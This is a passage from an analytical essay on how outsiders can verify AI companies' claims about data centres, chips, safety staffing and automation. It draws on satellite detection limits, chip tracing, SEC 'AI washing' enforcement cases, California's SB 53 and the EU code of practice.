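The company has quadrupled its published share without hiring anyone or changing anyone's work. A manager might have a good reason to combine those teams, so a reorganisation is not evidence of deception. An outsider could ask the company to apply the new definition to earlier years, which would show that the share had not grown.

### What happens when a measure affects reputation

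The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The same applies to public traces such as job adverts. Few customers or investors now choose an AI company by its job adverts, so companies have little reason to manipulate the adverts. If a well-known ranking started to count safety adverts, companies would have a reason to post more of them, and the count would become less informative as more people relied on it.

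As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, companies control scores based on their own documents by choosing what to publish. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some may have poor security, while others may have good security but think it unwise to describe it. The easiest way to raise such a score is to publish a document, which may or may not come with better practice.

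A trace is more likely to survive this pressure if faking it costs more than the company would gain. At Abilene, the shell and fit-out of a building with about 103 MW of IT power cost roughly $680 million, excluding chips. A company could put up a roof and chillers for less, but it would still spend a great deal to support a claim that it could post on X for free. It would also need a utility to build the substation, or have to rely on neighbours not noticing that the site had no power lines. Cooling plants and substations should therefore remain good evidence of large claims even if every investor starts checking them, while adverts and job titles, which cost little to fake, should not.

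Physical traces are less reliable when a company wants to look smaller than it is. The Federation of American Scientists notes that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, as are some substations in hot countries. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could put this equipment indoors at modest extra cost. So far, AI developers have had more to gain from looking large, but opposition to data centres gives them a growing reason to look small.

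Companies can also learn how to defeat a method once it is published. From Epoch AI's public formulas, for example, they can work out which equipment to put indoors. Baker and colleagues suggest that treaty inspectors could open some of their checks to public review and keep others secret. A research group could similarly withhold a few of the clues it uses.

### Could a developer hide a whole data centre?

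Researchers have studied this question mostly for treaties, which a government might break by building a secret site. There is no known case of an AI developer hiding a large working data centre, but their findings give a limit on what outsiders could miss.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can mostly detect sites above about 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 10 MW site needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers, which looks odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site of about 1 MW can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one of about 100 kW fits entirely in a 12-metre shipping container.

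The 10 MW figure comes from the researcher Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of one program for recognising data centres. The program found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below. Those four ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the true detection limit could be well below 10 MW.

Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is easier than knowing where to look for one, so the software's ability to do the first does not contradict Epoch AI's warning that it can easily miss sites under 100 MW. If the software checked a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce 10,000 false alarms. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, so someone would have to examine at least seven ordinary buildings for every real site.

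Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They use chip sales to set a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. That is about nine times the number in the first cluster at Colossus 2, but many of the untraced chips probably belong to small buyers who have nothing to hide.

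Baker and colleagues write that satellite images and open sources "would struggle" to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, if their operators are careful. They also see a problem in training spread across many small clusters, which developers are getting better at. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 239 MW of IT power, so a company would need at least 24 sites to match it while keeping each one under 10 MW.

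Those 24 sites would still need chips, staff and electricity. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers, and records that follow each chip from the factory, to work even when the sites are small. Training a leading model has involved many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A company that hides a data centre underwater must also hire one of the few firms that know how to build one, which adds potential witnesses. Fewer people may know as AI does more of the work, which would make whistleblowing a weaker safeguard.

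Infrared images may help identify data centres that look like ordinary buildings by day. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures around the clock because its chips run constantly. They also think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, so a building's warmth would not show that it is used for AI.

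### Penalties for lying to investors

American securities law is the strongest deterrent to false claims about chips, power and contracts. Investors who buy shares under a registration statement, such as an S-1, can sue over an important false statement in it without proving that the company knew it was false. For most other statements, they must show that the speaker lied or was reckless. An S-1 is therefore more trustworthy than a press release, but a company can still leave out an unflattering detail, as SpaceX did with its construction cost.

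The SEC and federal prosecutors have also brought cases over AI washing, which means overstating to investors or customers how far a company has or uses AI:

| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or allege | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to help choose investments | It did not use the data in this way | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
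| Presto, a restaurant technology company | Its own AI took drive-through orders without people | People abroad handled most orders | Order to stop, no penalty |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed customers' purchases | Contractors did it by hand | Criminal charges against the founder |

The SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, in March 2024. Delphia made its claims from 2019 to 2023 in SEC filings, a press release and its website, according to FinanceFeeds' *SEC sues Delphia and Global Predictions out of $400,000 for “AI washing”*. Global Predictions made some of its claims on social media, so the agency treats such posts as within its reach.

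Presto's case, which the SEC (2025) settled the following January, shows how a narrowly defined metric can mislead. Presto reported a high rate of orders completed without human intervention. According to the SEC's order, the rate counted only intervention by restaurant staff, while workers mainly in the Philippines and India processed the vast majority of orders. Presto had also presented another company's technology as its own. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) explains that the SEC imposed no penalty because of Presto's poor finances and its cooperation.

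Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, faces much heavier potential penalties. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. They allege that he raised more than $40 million from investors by describing the app as automated when its automation rate was effectively zero. Nate was a private company, so the case shows that AI developers can face fraud charges even if they have not sold shares to the public.

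These cases involved small companies whose claims were straightforwardly false. An employee could have told investigators that people were taking the orders. A claim that a model does "most" of a company's research would be far harder to disprove in court, because the company could choose among several reasonable ways to measure "most". The fines are also too small to deter a large developer, though a lawsuit can reveal emails and damage a share sale.

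### California's SB 53 and the European code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and must not make false statements about whether they follow it.

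The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, or about $2.3 million an hour, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than half an hour of that spending. Damage to a company's reputation is probably a larger threat than the penalty.

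The vaguer a company's framework is, the harder it is to prove that the company has misdescribed its compliance. In an early complaint in February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied it, arguing that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

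SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who knows that a chip count is wrong would have to rely on other laws for protection.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to give the people responsible for managing severe risks suitable staff, money, computing power and access to information. The code sets no minimum number or share for these resources. Signatories report mainly to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see the staffing figures. But the Commission can request information under the AI Act and fine a company that gives a misleading answer, so inflating a number in that answer is riskier than inflating it in a blog post.

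### Claims that fall between the rules

| Claim | Main legal risk | What usually escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count in an S-1 | Investors can sue without proving intent | Undefined terms, such as "compute power" |
| Chief executive's post about a data centre | Securities fraud | Ambiguous posts, and false ones without proof of intent |
| Opening date | Securities fraud, if managers knew it was false | Honest forecasts that turn out wrong |
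| A model's ability | Fraud and deceptive advertising rules | Vague praise |
| Number of safety staff | SB 53, if it bears on catastrophic risk | Generous definitions of "safety" |

A chief executive can face legal consequences for a social media post. In 2018, Musk posted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC sued, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. But in 2023 a jury found him not liable in an investor lawsuit over the same post, so even a false statement about a listed company's shares may not lead to damages.

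Elon Musk's January 2026 post about a gigawatt at Colossus 2 would be harder to challenge. xAI was still private, so few people could show that they had bought its shares because of the post. They would also have to prove what he meant by a gigawatt and that he knew the claim was untrue. SB 53 would not apply, because a claim about a data centre's size is not a statement about catastrophic risk. Residents who breathed the turbines' exhaust had rights under pollution law, but those rights did not cover the accuracy of the post. Outside checking is most useful for claims like this one, where the main penalty for exaggeration is lost credibility.

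The law protects forecasts more than other claims. Listed companies can usually avoid liability for a wrong prediction if they warn investors what might prevent it from coming true, although this does not apply to initial public offerings. A listed developer that promises an automated researcher by a certain date, with suitable warnings, therefore faces little legal risk if it misses the date, though it may be embarrassed.

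### Comparing AI claims with hiring and patents

Researchers can look for AI washing across many companies by comparing how much each one talks about AI with how much it seems to do. They count mentions of AI in annual reports or investor calls, then measure the share of job adverts, employees or patents that involve AI. A company that ranks near the top for mentions and near the bottom for hiring may be AI washing.

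Presto's case shows the value of the comparison and its main weakness. A company that hired many order takers and few AI engineers would have stood out, but a restaurant supplier that openly bought a working product from someone else would have had the same hiring pattern. Patents are also limited as a signal because applications usually stay secret for 18 months and many software companies file few of them. Mentions of AI include warnings about it as well as boasts.

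Comparing a company's claims with its staff, job adverts and patents is least useful for AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many AI specialists, so outsiders could not use this comparison to tell whether they were exaggerating what a model can do. It might work for narrower claims. If a developer said it had a major robotics programme but had no robotics staff, job adverts or patents after two years, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the claim.

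### What the watchers have to gain

The people who check these claims have interests too. Hunterbrook Media's investment affiliate could profit from trading in companies the newsroom investigates. Hunterbrook disclosed that the affiliate held no positions related to the article on Piqua, but warned that this could change. SemiAnalysis and SynMax sell their data, the AI Now Institute wants local governments to ban NDAs, and the Southern Environmental Law Center represents xAI's opponents in court.

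These interests affect which subjects the watchers choose more clearly than they affect the facts the watchers report. Hunterbrook Media had a reason to look for an embarrassing owner in Piqua, but anyone can look up the same Nevada filing. Readers are much less able to check a forecast when the firm selling it keeps its model private. Developers' representatives have interests too, and McDonald, who explained the NDAs, has clients who use them.

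Observers with no obvious stake also make mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists described xAI's 35 turbines as a clear violation of a permit for 15, but the county did not grant that permit until three months after the photographs appeared. Anyone who trusted the study because its author had nothing to sell would have repeated the error, which they could have caught by checking the permit's date.
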